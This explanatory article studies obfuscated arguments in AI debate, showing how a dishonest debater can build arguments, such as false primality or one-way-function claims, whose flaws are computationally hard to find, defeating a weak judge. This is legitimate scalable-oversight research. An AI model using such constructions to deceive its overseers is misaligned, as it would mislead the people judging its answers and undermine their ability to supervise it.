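# Arguments whose flaws are computationally hard to locate

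## Knowing that an argument is flawed and knowing where

A person can be certain that an argument contains a mistake without being able to say which step is wrong. If a forty-page derivation ends in "0 = 1", for example, at least one line must be wrong, but the false conclusion does not show which. A reader can usually find the mistake by checking the lines one at a time, but for some arguments this would take more computation than anyone can realistically carry out. These arguments have become a concern in research on AI debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers analyse them using computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work a problem requires.

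### Debate with a weak judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge may know far less than either debater. Someone who cannot assess a long proof or a complicated plan may still be able to assess one narrow disagreement about it, provided the debaters focus on the right one. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, and Irving and colleagues treated whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. If it does, systems trained on the outcomes of many debates should learn that honest answers win. Developers have begun to try this. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post from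 Google DeepMind's alignment team, describes language models trained by debating mathematics problems before a judge that was also a language model.

The debaters can choose their own answers and can even agree. But the theory is easiest to follow if the roles are fixed, with an honest debater defending the correct answer and a dishonest one defending a false answer.

A debate can be short because it covers only part of the argument. To defend a claim, a debater splits it into subclaims that together imply it. The opponent picks the subclaim it says is false, the debater splits that one, and they repeat this until they reach a subclaim small enough for the judge to check. All the subclaims the debater could be asked to produce form an argument tree, whose leaves are the subclaims that nobody splits further. A debate follows one branch from the top of the tree to one leaf, and the judge rules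 only on that leaf.

Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater rejects the proof and says it first goes wrong at a lemma on page 1729. The other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they narrow the dispute until it concerns a single inference. The challenger cannot switch to a different mistake after naming the first one. This rule is demanding because the challenger has to know where the mistake is before the debate begins.

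The judge's ruling on one leaf is evidence about the whole tree only if the opponent searched the tree for a bad leaf. Beth Barnes, who ran early experiments on debate, explained in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan that if the leaf attacked after such a search turns out to be sound, the judge has some reason to trust the leaves the judge did not check. If the opponent chose the leaf at random, the judge has hardly any reason to trust the others.

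### A tree with eight leaves

In an invented example, the dishonest side claims that a company's eight departments spent a total of 80 million last year. The true total is 81 million. The dishonest side lists department 6 as spending 9 million when it spent 10 million, and the other seven figures are correct.

The dishonest side defends the total by saying that departments 1 to 4 spent 41 million and departments 5 to 8 spent 39 million. An honest side that has seen every department's receipts challenges the second figure. The dishonest side splits it into 19 million for departments 5 and 6 and 20 million for departments 7 and 8, and the honest side challenges the 19 million. The last split gives 10 million for department 5 and 9 million for department 6. The honest side challenges the 9 million, the judge looks at one set of receipts, and the honest side wins after three choices.

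Now suppose the honest side has seen only the company's bank statement, which shows 81 million going out. It is still certain that the claimed total is false, but it doesn't know where the error is, so it picks a half of the tree at random at each of the three splits. Its chance of reaching department 6 is ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 8. Otherwise the debate ends at a correct figure, and the judge finds nothing wrong and gives the win to the dishonest side.

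The gap widens quickly as the tree grows. A tree with *d* levels of two-way splits has 2^*d* leaves. A side that knows where the false leaf is needs *d* choices to reach it, while a side that guesses succeeds with probability 1/2^*d*, or about one in a million for twenty levels. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that if each claim splits into *q* subclaims, searching the whole tree takes on the order of *q*^*d* steps.

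Barnes and her colleagues later added a rule that gives more weight to what the debaters know. A debater must give up a small part of its score to choose the next branch. A debater that knows where the error lies loses points at each level but regains them by winning at the bottom, while one that is guessing usually recovers nothing.

In the second version of the ledger case, the honest side lacks information that it could get by looking at the receipts. In the arguments that trouble debate researchers, both sides already have all the information that determines whether each leaf is true, and they lack only the computing power to work it out.

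### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued over physics problems before judges who knew little physics. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to escape defeat, such as evasion and ambiguous wording, and changed the rules to block them. Even after these changes, a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

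They called this an obfuscated argument. In their definition, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, and a small number of flawed steps makes the argument invalid. The argument is so large that no simple search is likely to find a flaw. Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest side can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano add that the honest side must be unable to convince the judge that its opponent should be expected to point out a flaw if one was present. Otherwise, the opponent's failure to name a flaw in an honest argument would count in that argument's favour.

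The small number of flaws matters because an argument with many flaws is easy to expose. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that counts as true if most of 99 published papers correctly support it. If a debater says that 66 of them do but the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be bad. An opponent who picks one at random has about a 1 in 4 chance of exposing the lie, and will probably need only a few tries. If the debater says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, one bad paper is enough to overturn it, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it. Similarly, a conjunctive argument fails if any one of its steps is false, so the opponent may have to check every step.

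One reason to require that the dishonest side be ignorant too is that the two debaters may be copies of one model, and Irving and colleagues suggested letting each read the other's internal activations. Each side could then find out about an error the other knows about, but this doesn't help if neither side knows.

The evidence that people can produce such arguments at will is limited. Barnes told Filan that she and her colleagues had written a number of them and judged by eye that the method seemed to work, but had not shown this in a way that should convince others.

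### Writing the argument out

If an argument is written out in full as *L* steps, and a checker can test each step by itself, the checker will find a flaw in at most *L* tests, wherever it is. The steps include the leaves and the inferences that lead from subclaims to the claims above them. The ledger has eight leaves and seven additions, so fifteen tests are enough to find its flaw. The checker can fail to find a flaw only if the argument is too long to write out or some of its steps cannot be tested.

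Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with enough computation to check every step, the debaters could write out their entire arguments and a model that had learned to imitate a human judge could read them for errors. Elaborate rules for choosing branches would then be unnecessary. When a commenter on their report proposed much the same thing, the reply was that this works only for arguments short enough for the debaters to write down. Barnes and Christiano had hoped debate would let a judge trust arguments far larger than anyone could write.

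The judge does not have to carry out the *L* checks. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules under which one debater writes out a complete computation, the other searches it for a mistake, and the judge looks only at the disputed place. For a computation of *T* steps, the debaters' work grows roughly as *T* log *T*, while the number of questions that go to a human stays constant as *T* grows. An honest debater with limited computing power can win even against an opponent without that limit. The drawback is that a debater has to write out so much. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. The system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible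 objection in advance.

A branching argument can easily become too large for anyone to write out in full. A tree with forty levels of two-way splits has about 1.1 trillion leaves. A debate reaches one leaf in forty choices, but a checker that tested a thousand leaves a second would need about 35 years to cover them all.

Uncheckable steps are harder to picture. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because the rule worked well throughout its training. That claim takes up one line of an argument, but to test it a checker would have to go back through all the training data. The debater could split it into one claim about each half of the data, and keep splitting until each piece was easy to test, but the argument would then be enormous. The two ways of hiding a flaw are therefore more similar than they seem, because a debater can often make an uncheckable step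 checkable by making the argument longer.

### What "computationally hard" means

Whether *L* is too large depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. For example, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes below a number with *n* binary digits takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only about twenty more digits in the same time. Complexity theorists contrast this exponential growth with polynomial growth, in which the number of steps rises as a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². At *n* = 1,000, *n*² is one million, while 2^(*n*/2) has 151 digits. Theorists usually treat problems that take polynomial time as feasible and those that take exponential time as infeasible. This convention is rough, but good enough to separate what a debater can do from what it cannot.

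A problem can be hard in the worst case and still be easy nearly always. Worst-case hardness means only that every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs, which may be rare or difficult to find. A dishonest debater needs hard cases that it can produce whenever it has a false claim to defend. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) surveys the theory of problems that are hard on typical inputs, where every efficient algorithm fails on a noticeable share of the cases that come up. Cryptography also depends on problems that are hard on typical inputs, because a code that is unbreakable for only a few keys is useless.

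Nobody has proved that hardness of this kind exists. It would follow from the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs, and most cryptography relies on their existence. Nobody has shown that it follows from P ≠ NP alone, the unproven conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe the step from P ≠ NP to one-way functions as a long-standing open question, and review results showing that certain natural methods of proof cannot settle it. Calling a flaw computationally hard to locate therefore means that no known method finds it with realistic resources, and that experts would be very surprised by one that did.

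### Debaters with unlimited computing power

A debater with unlimited computing power does not have this problem. It can work out the truth of every leaf before the debate begins, then steer the debate to the false one. Irving and colleagues assumed such debaters when they proved their main theoretical result, that perfect play in debate with a polynomial-time judge can settle every question in PSPACE. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponential time.

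Their example of counting primes shows where the assumption enters. A dishonest side states a false count of the primes below *x*, along with a count for the lower half of the range. Together these imply a count for the upper half, so the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the honest side says which. The dishonest side divides that half again, and after about *n* rounds the dispute has shrunk to whether one number is prime, which the judge can check. Until then, the judge does little more than add and subtract. But the honest side has to know in the first round which half contains an error, and for that it needs the true counts. With *n* = 200, computing them would take about 10³⁰ steps by the best method that Irving and colleagues cite.

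Barnes and Christiano did not expect real systems to have such power, and called the comparison with complexity classes an analogy. They had hoped that trained models would make up for this with clever internal representations, and could unpack only the parts of an argument a judge needed to see. They came to think this was too optimistic, because the concepts that let a model answer a question quickly may be useless for finding the error in an argument that an opponent has built along quite different lines. They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions in the class MA, which are those with a proof short enough to write down and check in polynomial time using some randomness. This restates the limit of *L* checks in terms of complexity classes.

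Limits on computing power can hurt one side of a debate more than the other, because a misleading argument can take little computation to build even when its flaw takes a lot to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the problem of obfuscated arguments as one where the dishonest side follows an efficient strategy and the honest side can win only by solving an intractable problem. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) still considered it unclear whether debate works at all when the debaters' computation is bounded. Barnes and Christiano's simplest example of such an imbalance needs only a two-line argument and one large number that nobody can factor.

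## A false claim of primality

Barnes and Christiano's number is RSA-2048, which has 617 decimal digits (2,048 bits). The company RSA Security made it by multiplying two secret primes and published the product as a challenge. In Barnes and Christiano's example, two debaters dispute whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. The honest side says that it does and supports this with a quick test that distinguishes primes from composite numbers. The dishonest side says that it has none. It picks a number X and argues that no prime below X divides RSA-2048, and that no prime above X does either. The honest side can be certain that at least one of these claims is false, but it doesn't know which. Barnes and Christiano meant this as a simple illustration and did not expect it to defeat a real debate, because the honest side might persuade the judge in some other way.

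Repeating the same step gives a whole argument tree for any composite number N. The dishonest side starts by claiming that no number from 2 up to √N divides N. If that were true, N would be prime, because two numbers larger than √N have a product larger than N. The dishonest side then splits the range into intervals and claims that none of them contains a divisor. Whenever the honest side challenges an interval, the dishonest side splits it again, until the challenged interval holds a single number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use *q* intervals at each step, but two are enough.

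Every inference in this tree is valid, since a range contains no divisor if neither of its halves does. The leaves are claims such as "71 does not divide N", which a judge can check with one division, and almost all of them are true. The dishonest side only has to calculate midpoints to build the part of the tree that a debate visits. It doesn't need to know the factors of N, so the honest side would learn nothing by reading its opponent's internal activations.

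### A worked example

For example, N = 8051 is 83 × 97. Its square root is about 89.7, so the dishonest side claims that no number from 2 to 89 divides it. Of these 88 numbers, only 83 is a divisor. An honest side that knows this can reach the false leaf in seven choices.

| Choice | Lower half | Upper half | Half containing 83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–45 | 46–89 | upper |
| 2 | 46–67 | 68–89 | upper |
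| 3 | 68–78 | 79–89 | upper |
| 4 | 79–84 | 85–89 | lower |
| 5 | 79–81 | 82–84 | upper |
| 6 | 82–83 | 84 | lower |
| 7 | 82 | 83 | upper |

The judge then divides 8051 by 83, gets exactly 97, and rules for the honest side. If the honest side picks halves at random instead, it has a 1 in 128 chance of reaching 83.

Anyone can factor 8051 with a pocket calculator, so the honest side has no reason to guess. But it can also prove that 8051 is composite without finding either factor, 83 or 97. Dividing 2^8050 by 8051 leaves a remainder of 2274, and the remainder would be 1 if 8051 were prime.

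### Tests that find no factor

This test relies on Fermat's little theorem. If N is prime and *a* is a whole number that N does not divide, then *a*^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by N. The proof starts by multiplying each of the numbers 1, 2, …, N−1 by *a* and taking remainders on division by N. Two of these remainders could be equal only if N divided *a* times the difference between two of the original numbers, which is impossible because a prime divides a product only if it divides one of the factors. The remainders are therefore the original numbers in some order. So the product of the multiplied numbers, which is *a*^(N−1) times the product of the original numbers, leaves the same remainder as the original product. Cancelling the original product, which is possible because N is prime, leaves *a*^(N−1) with remainder 1.

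A remainder of 2274 therefore contradicts the assumption that 8051 is prime. The proof uses all the numbers below N together and does not test whether any particular one divides N, so a failed test does not identify a divisor.

The test is also fast. Although 2^8050 has 2,424 digits, a person can find the answer with 12 squarings and 8 doublings by keeping only the remainder after each step. For a 2,048-bit number, the same method takes about 2,000 squarings, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second. Trying every possible divisor up to the square root would take around 10³⁰⁸ divisions.

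Some composite numbers pass Fermat's test. The smallest that passes for every *a* with which it shares no factor is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. The Miller–Rabin test, which Gary Miller (1975) and Michael Rabin (1980) developed, fixes this weakness by using a second fact about primes. If N is prime, the only numbers below N whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by N are 1 and N−1, because *x*² − 1 equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1), and a prime that divides this product must divide one of its two factors.

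The test halves N−1 until the result is odd, raises *a* to that odd power, and squares repeatedly until it reaches *a*^(N−1), taking the remainder after division by N at each step. If N is prime, the remainders either start at 1 or reach N−1 before the last squaring. Any other sequence proves that N is composite. For 8051, one halving gives 4025, and 2^4025 leaves a remainder of 460. If 8051 were prime, the remainder would be 1 or 8050. Every odd composite number fails for at least three quarters of the possible values of *a*, so the chance that one passes forty random trials is less than 1 in 10²⁴.

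The Miller–Rabin test can occasionally produce a factor. The square of 1163 is 168 × 8051 + 1, so it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8051, even though 1163 is neither 1 nor 8050. Therefore 8051 divides 1162 × 1164 without dividing either number. Euclid's method takes a few steps to compute the largest number that divides both 1162 and 8051, which is 83. A debater who happened to test 8051 with *a* = 1163 would therefore be able to locate the flaw.

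But this hardly ever happens. Of the 8,050 values of *a* from 1 to 8050, only four give a remainder of 1 when raised to the power 8050. They are 1, 1163, 6888 and 8050, and only 1163 and 6888 lead to a factor. The others fail with a remainder such as 2274, and nobody knows a quick way to turn that into a factor. If N is the product of two primes *p* and *q*, the number of values that give 1 is the square of the greatest common divisor of *p*−1 and *q*−1. For large random primes, this is usually so small compared with N that a debater would have a better chance of guessing a factor.

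### Choosing correctly means factoring

Suppose a debater could always name a half that contains a factor. Anyone could then factor N by repeatedly cutting the range in two and asking the debater which half to keep. The range up to the square root of a 2,048-bit number holds fewer than 2¹⁰²⁴ numbers, so this takes at most 1,024 choices. An efficient strategy for always winning the debate would therefore give an efficient way to factor, so no such strategy exists if factoring is computationally hard.

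If the honest side won even one in a million debates about freshly made 2,048-bit products, its choices in the debates it won would reveal those products' factors. Cryptographers assume that factoring even one such product in a million is infeasible, though nobody has proved it.

Asking for more detail at each step doesn't help the honest side. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the complexity theory of debate, describes a version in which the dishonest side lists all its intervals at once and claims that each is free of factors. At most two of these claims are false, but the honest side can't tell which, so it has to check every interval, and checking even one can be a hard problem.

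### Where to divide the range

Barnes and Christiano say X should be a number that the debaters think a factor is about as likely to lie below as above. The midpoint of the range is a poor choice of X for a typical RSA number. Its two primes usually have the same number of bits, so for a 2,048-bit N both are below 2¹⁰²⁴. The smaller prime equals N divided by the larger one, so it must be greater than N/2¹⁰²⁴, which is always at least 0.7 times √N. The lower half of the range is therefore empty, and an honest side that knows how people make RSA numbers would get its first choice right without any work. In *New RSA number factored*, for example, Cook prints both factors of RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number, and the smaller is about 94 per cent of the square root.

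A careful dishonest side would put X inside the range where the factor could be. For 8051, someone who knows only that both factors have seven bits can work out that the smaller one lies between 64 and 89. The primes in that range are 67, 71, 73, 79, 83 and 89, so X = 76 leaves three on each side. A badly placed X does the dishonest side little harm, because it gives away only a choice or two and hundreds of others remain.

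Where the range ends matters more. Over the full range from 2 to 8050, the argument has two false leaves, 83 and 97, because every factor below the square root has a partner above it. Barnes and Christiano's two claims, read literally, cover the full range, which gives the honest side a correct first choice whatever X is. The larger prime is above X if X is below √N, and the smaller prime is below X if X is above √N. Stopping at √N removes this guaranteed choice and the second flaw without weakening the argument, because every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Leaving the second flaw in would only about double a guessing side's chance of finding a flaw.

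### Half of the bits are enough

Each correct choice halves the interval, which fixes roughly one more of the leading bits of the smaller prime *p*. The second half of the descent is easy for the honest side because of a result Don Coppersmith proved in 1996. If N is the product of two primes of similar size, anyone who knows the leading half of the bits of one prime can compute the rest in polynomial time. An earlier method by Ron Rivest and Adi Shamir needed about two thirds of the bits.

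The worked example is large enough to show the idea. After three correct choices, the honest side knows that 8051 has a factor *p* between 79 and 89. It writes *p* as 79 + *x*, where *x* is between 0 and 10. Since *p* divides both 79 + *x* and 8051, it also divides

(79 + *x*)(*x* − 101) + 8051 = *x*² − 22*x* + 72.

The 101 is 8051/79 rounded down, which keeps this expression small. For *x* from 0 to 10, its value stays between −48 and 72. Because *p* is at least 79, the only multiple of *p* in that range is 0, so *x*² − 22*x* + 72 = 0. The solutions are 4 and 18, and only 4 lies in the interval, so *p* = 83. The honest side can now make its last four choices without guessing or testing any divisors.

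A number of realistic size requires more than one quadratic expression. In the version of the method that textbooks now teach, due to Nicholas Howgrave-Graham, the solver writes down many polynomials whose values at the unknown *x* are all multiples of the same power of *p*. A procedure called lattice reduction then finds a combination of them with small coefficients. The combination's value at *x* is also a multiple of that power, so if it is smaller in size than the power, it must be 0. Solving an ordinary equation then gives *x*.

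In a debate about a 2,048-bit number, the interval left after 512 correct choices still holds around 2⁵¹² candidates. That is too many to try one by one, but Coppersmith's method finds the factor among them. The honest side therefore has to guess only the first 512 or so choices. Even so, its chance of getting them all right is about 1 in 10¹⁵⁴. If it makes a wrong choice early, it can later use the method to discover that its interval contains no factor, but the rules do not let it go back.

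A discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why factoring suits a dishonest debater. When searching for the best plan, for example, a debater can often find a decent answer while knowing that more work would find a better one. An opponent that uses more computation can then overturn the answer, and the judge can settle the dispute by checking whether extra resources change it. In factoring, a debater can do much more computation and still find nothing. Even after ruling out every divisor up to 10²⁰, it still doesn't know which half to choose.

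### Composite numbers with no known factor

RSA-2048 is a real example of a number that is known to be composite but that nobody has publicly factored. RSA Security said that it kept no record of the two primes. Anyone can check that the number is composite by running the Miller–Rabin test on it, without trusting the company.

In other examples, nobody hid the factors. The Fermat numbers have the form 2^(2^*n*) + 1, written F*n*, and a test related to Fermat's decides whether a Fermat number is prime. Jeff Young and Duncan Buell used it in the late 1980s to show that F20, which has 315,653 digits, is composite. In 1999 Richard Crandall, Ernst Mayer and Jason Papadopoulos did the same for F24, which has 5,050,446 digits. More than two decades later, nobody had found a factor of either number. Nobody knew how many prime factors each has, so a false argument that F20 is prime might contain several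 false leaves.

Such a gap can close. Mathematicians proved in the early 1960s that F14 is composite, and the first factor turned up in 2010.

### Factoring records

A debater that can factor N can win the debate about N, so the factoring record shows how large N must be for the construction to work. For six years the largest factored challenge number was RSA-250, which has 829 bits. Factoring it took the equivalent of 2,700 years on one processor core, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the earlier record, told Scientific American that he would expect factoring the larger number to take about three times as much computation (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*).

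Lu later published his method, and Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* summarises it. He used the general number field sieve, the standard method for factoring large numbers, and ran the most demanding parts on graphics chips (GPUs). AI coding agents helped him write and tune the code. The computation took about two weeks and used about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000. It involved no new algorithm. Before the factorisation, a claim that RSA-260 is prime would have made a good obfuscated argument, but now any debater can show that it is false by looking up one of the factors.

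The record lasted less than a month. Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 in September with help from the company's model Claude and up to 2,048 GPUs, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026). CoinGape's *Anthropic's Claude-Found Cryptography Breakthrough Won't Affect RSA, Says Nadim Kobeissi* also mentions the result.

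Despite these advances, RSA-2048 is still far from being factored. Cook estimates that factoring it would take about 10¹⁰ times as much work as factoring RSA-260, which at Lu's rate is more than a hundred billion GPU-years. The estimate assumes that nobody finds a better algorithm, and several results of 2026 bear on that assumption.

In November Google published a paper that it credits to Cogentic, a system of AI agents. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that the paper claims the first improvement since 1992 in the proven running time of factoring a number N. Mathematicians write such times as L[α, *c*], meaning *e* raised to the power *c* (ln N)^α (ln ln N)^(1−α), with smaller terms left out. The 1992 result was L[1/2, 1] and the new claim is L[1/3, 105]. Lowering α from 1/2 to 1/3 makes the time grow more slowly once N is large enough.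 But with *c* = 105, the formula gives about 10¹⁹⁰⁰ steps for a 2,048-bit number, many more than trial division needs. The number field sieve already appears to run in L[1/3, *c*] time with *c* below 2, though nobody has proved this without extra assumptions. Outsiders had not yet checked the Cogentic proof when Exame reported on it, but even if it is correct, it gives a debater no practical help.

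Other work attacks RSA in situations a debater would not be in. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes a method that reduces the number of operations needed to attack a basic form of 2,048-bit RSA from 2¹¹² to 2⁹⁰. The attacker first has to send billions of queries to a device that holds the secret key, and a debater who has only N has nothing to query. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT, reports that Google DeepMind's agents found a way to share work when factoring many 1,024-bit numbers, so that each further number takes about a thirtieth of the computation. This could matter to a dishonest side that used many numbers of that size, but it doesn't threaten 2,048-bit ones.

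In late November rumours spread that an AI company had found a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. The paper that Anthropic released on 30 November concerned other encryption schemes, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*, and nobody had published such an algorithm. Even a real one might be too slow to expose the flaw. *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?*, from ilSoftware.it, considers a method that takes *n*¹⁰ steps for an *n*-bit number. For RSA-2048 that is about 1.3 × 10³³ steps, which would take 41 million years at 10¹⁸ steps a second.

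### Quantum computers

A large quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time, using an algorithm that Peter Shor found in 1994. The algorithm also solves the discrete logarithm problem, on which other cryptographic constructions depend. To factor a number, it looks for the kind of number that the Miller–Rabin test finds only by luck. When 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are divided by 8051, the remainders repeat after 1,968 steps. Halfway through the cycle, 2^984 leaves a remainder of 1163, which is one of the two numbers that revealed the factor 83. Nobody knows how to find the length of such a cycle quickly on an ordinary computer when N is large. Shor's algorithm finds it efficiently, and if the halfway point of one cycle is useless, the user tries another starting number.

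Estimates of the quantum resources required have fallen quickly, as *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) recounts. A design by Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå needed 20 million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and 2.7 billion Toffoli gates, an elementary operation that is demanding to perform. Gidney later reduced the qubit count to below one million. The 2026 paper uses language models to search for better circuits and reduces the gate count to below one billion.

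Two other designs use different hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates that factoring RSA-2048 would take about 67,000 qubits made from single atoms, or about 102,000 if the machine does more of the work in parallel. The 10,000 in its title is not for RSA-2048. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits with built-in protection against one kind of error, and the estimate assumes that this kind of error never occurs. All these figures are for machines that nobody has built. Cook says that quantum computers cannot yet factor even 21 without cheating.

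## One-way functions, preimages and hash collisions

Besides factoring, a dishonest debater could use many other problems that come from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Suppose an efficient algorithm is given the output *f*(*x*) for a random *n*-bit input *x*. The function *f* is hard to invert if, as *n* grows, every such algorithm's chance of finding any input with that output shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in *n*. Multiplying two random primes of equal length appears to be one-way in this sense.

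A dishonest side can build an argument tree from such a function by publishing an output *y*, claiming that no input produces it, and repeatedly splitting the possible inputs as it split the possible divisors of N. The judge checks the last leaf by computing *f* once. An honest side that could reliably reach the false leaf could also invert the function.

The honest side also has to be sure that the original claim is false. In the factoring debate, it could use a primality test. For other functions, it can use a proof that every output has an input, or count inputs and outputs, though sometimes there is no proof.

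### Powers of 2 modulo 101

For each whole number *x* from 1 to 100, dividing 2^*x* by 101 leaves a remainder. When *x* = 10, the remainder is 14, because 2^10 = 1,024 = 10 × 101 + 14. Each remainder from 1 to 100 occurs for exactly one *x*.

Checking two powers is enough to prove that 2^1 through 2^100 leave different remainders when divided by 101. If two of them left the same remainder, 2 raised to the difference between their exponents would leave 1. By Fermat's little theorem, 2^100 leaves 1, so the smallest positive exponent that leaves 1 must divide 100. If it were less than 100, it would divide 50 or 20, so 2^50 or 2^20 would leave 1. But 2^50 leaves 100 and 2^20 leaves 95. No remainder repeats, so the hundred remainders are the numbers from 1 to 100 in some order.

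Some exponent therefore gives 3, but the proof does not identify it. The dishonest side claims that no exponent from 1 to 50 gives 3 and that none from 51 to 100 does. The exponent is 69, so an honest side that knows this challenges the second claim. It can then follow the false claim through smaller and smaller ranges (51–75, 64–75, 64–69 and 67–69) until only 69 is left. The judge then computes 2^69 and finds a remainder of 3.

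Which remainders can be reached depends on the base. Powers of 5 reach only 25 of the hundred remainders, and 3 is not among them, so it is true that no power of 5 leaves 3. To check that a base *g* reaches every remainder modulo a large prime *p*, a debater needs the prime factors of *p* − 1. In *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, Blum and Micali (1984) avoid factoring *p* − 1 by using Eric Bach's method to pick random numbers together with their factorisations until adding 1 to one of them gives a prime.

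Recovering *x* from the remainder of *g*^*x* is the discrete logarithm problem. No known method solves it in polynomial time on an ordinary computer for every large prime.

### Odd and even exponents

The dishonest side could also have split its claim into two claims, that no odd exponent gives 3 and that no even exponent does. This would have been a mistake, because the honest side could tell at once which one is false.

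Euler's criterion shows whether *x* is even or odd. Dividing 2^50 by 101 leaves 100, which is one less than 101 and so behaves like −1 in multiplication. If 2^*x* leaves a remainder of 3, then 3^50 leaves the same remainder as (2^50)^*x*, or (−1)^*x*, which is 1 when *x* is even and 100 when *x* is odd. The remainder of 3^50 is 100, so *x* is odd. Like Fermat's test, this is fast even for a 2,048-bit prime.

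For 101, the honest side can go further and find *x*. Because 4 and 25 both divide 100, similar tests reveal that *x* leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 and remainder 19 when divided by 25, and 69 is the only exponent up to 100 that fits. Blum and Micali credit Stephen Pohlig and Martin Hellman with showing that discrete logarithms are easy whenever *p* − 1 has only small prime factors. Such primes are a negligible share of all large primes. A careful dishonest side would choose *p* so that (*p* − 1)/2 is prime, because these tests then reveal only whether the exponent is odd or even. It would also avoid splitting on whether the exponent is odd or even.

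### Lower and upper halves

Nobody knows an efficient test for whether an exponent lies in the lower or upper half of its range. Blum and Micali proved that such a test would solve the discrete logarithm problem, even if it worked only for the first question in each debate.

Their algorithm finds the binary digits of the exponent from right to left. Euler's criterion gives the last digit. If it is 1, the algorithm divides the number by the base, which makes the exponent even. A number with an even exponent has two square roots modulo *p*, which a computer can find quickly, and their exponents differ by (*p* − 1)/2. One root therefore has an exponent in the lower half of the range, equal to half that number's exponent. The algorithm uses the test to identify this root, then repeats the process with it to find the next digit.

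Starting from 3 modulo 101, the steps are:

| Number | Exponent | After dividing by 2 if odd | Square roots | Root in lower half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | odd | 52 | 31, 70 | 70 |
| 70 | even | 70 | 26, 75 | 75 |
| 75 | odd | 88 | 47, 54 | 54 |
| 54 | even | 54 | 16, 85 | 16 |
| 16 | even | 16 | 4, 97 | 4 |
| 4 | even | 4 | 2, 99 | 2 |
| 2 | odd | 1 | stop | |

If we write 1 for odd and 0 for even and read from the bottom up, we get 1000101, which is 69 in binary. The only hard step in each row is the choice in the last column.

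### Guessing slightly better than chance

Blum and Micali's main theorem covers tests that are often wrong. Suppose that, for a prime *p* with *n* bits, a test correctly identifies which half of its range the exponent is in for at least a fraction ½ + 1/*Q*(*n*) of all remainders, where *Q* is a fixed polynomial. Then a randomised algorithm can use the test to find every discrete logarithm modulo *p* in expected polynomial time, even if nobody knows which of the test's answers are right.

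The algorithm gets reliable answers by repeating the test and taking the majority result. To decide between the two square roots of a number, it multiplies the number by *g*^(2*r*) for a random *r*, which adds a known amount to the exponent. It then applies the test to the roots of the product and divides the chosen root by *g*^*r* to get one of the original roots. With enough values of *r*, the root chosen most often is almost certainly the right one.

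A vote can be wrong if the addition takes the exponent past *p* − 1, where exponents wrap around. The algorithm avoids most such errors by working only with small exponents. It guesses roughly where the unknown exponent lies, subtracts that guess, and checks its final answer by raising *g* to it. If the check fails, it tries another guess. For a 2,048-bit prime and a test that is right 51 per cent of the time, the algorithm needs tens of millions of votes for each digit and up to tens of millions of starting guesses. This is polynomial but very slow, so the theorem is weaker evidence than it sounds for a prime of any particular size.

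Blum and Micali's theorem assumes without proof that discrete logarithms are hard. It uses a strong form of the assumption, in which, for any polynomial *P*, circuits that solve the problem for even a 1/*P*(*n*) share of *n*-bit primes must grow faster than every polynomial. The guarantee is also an average over remainders, so the dishonest side has to draw *y* at random. If it chose *y* = 4 with base 2, anyone could see that the exponent is 2.

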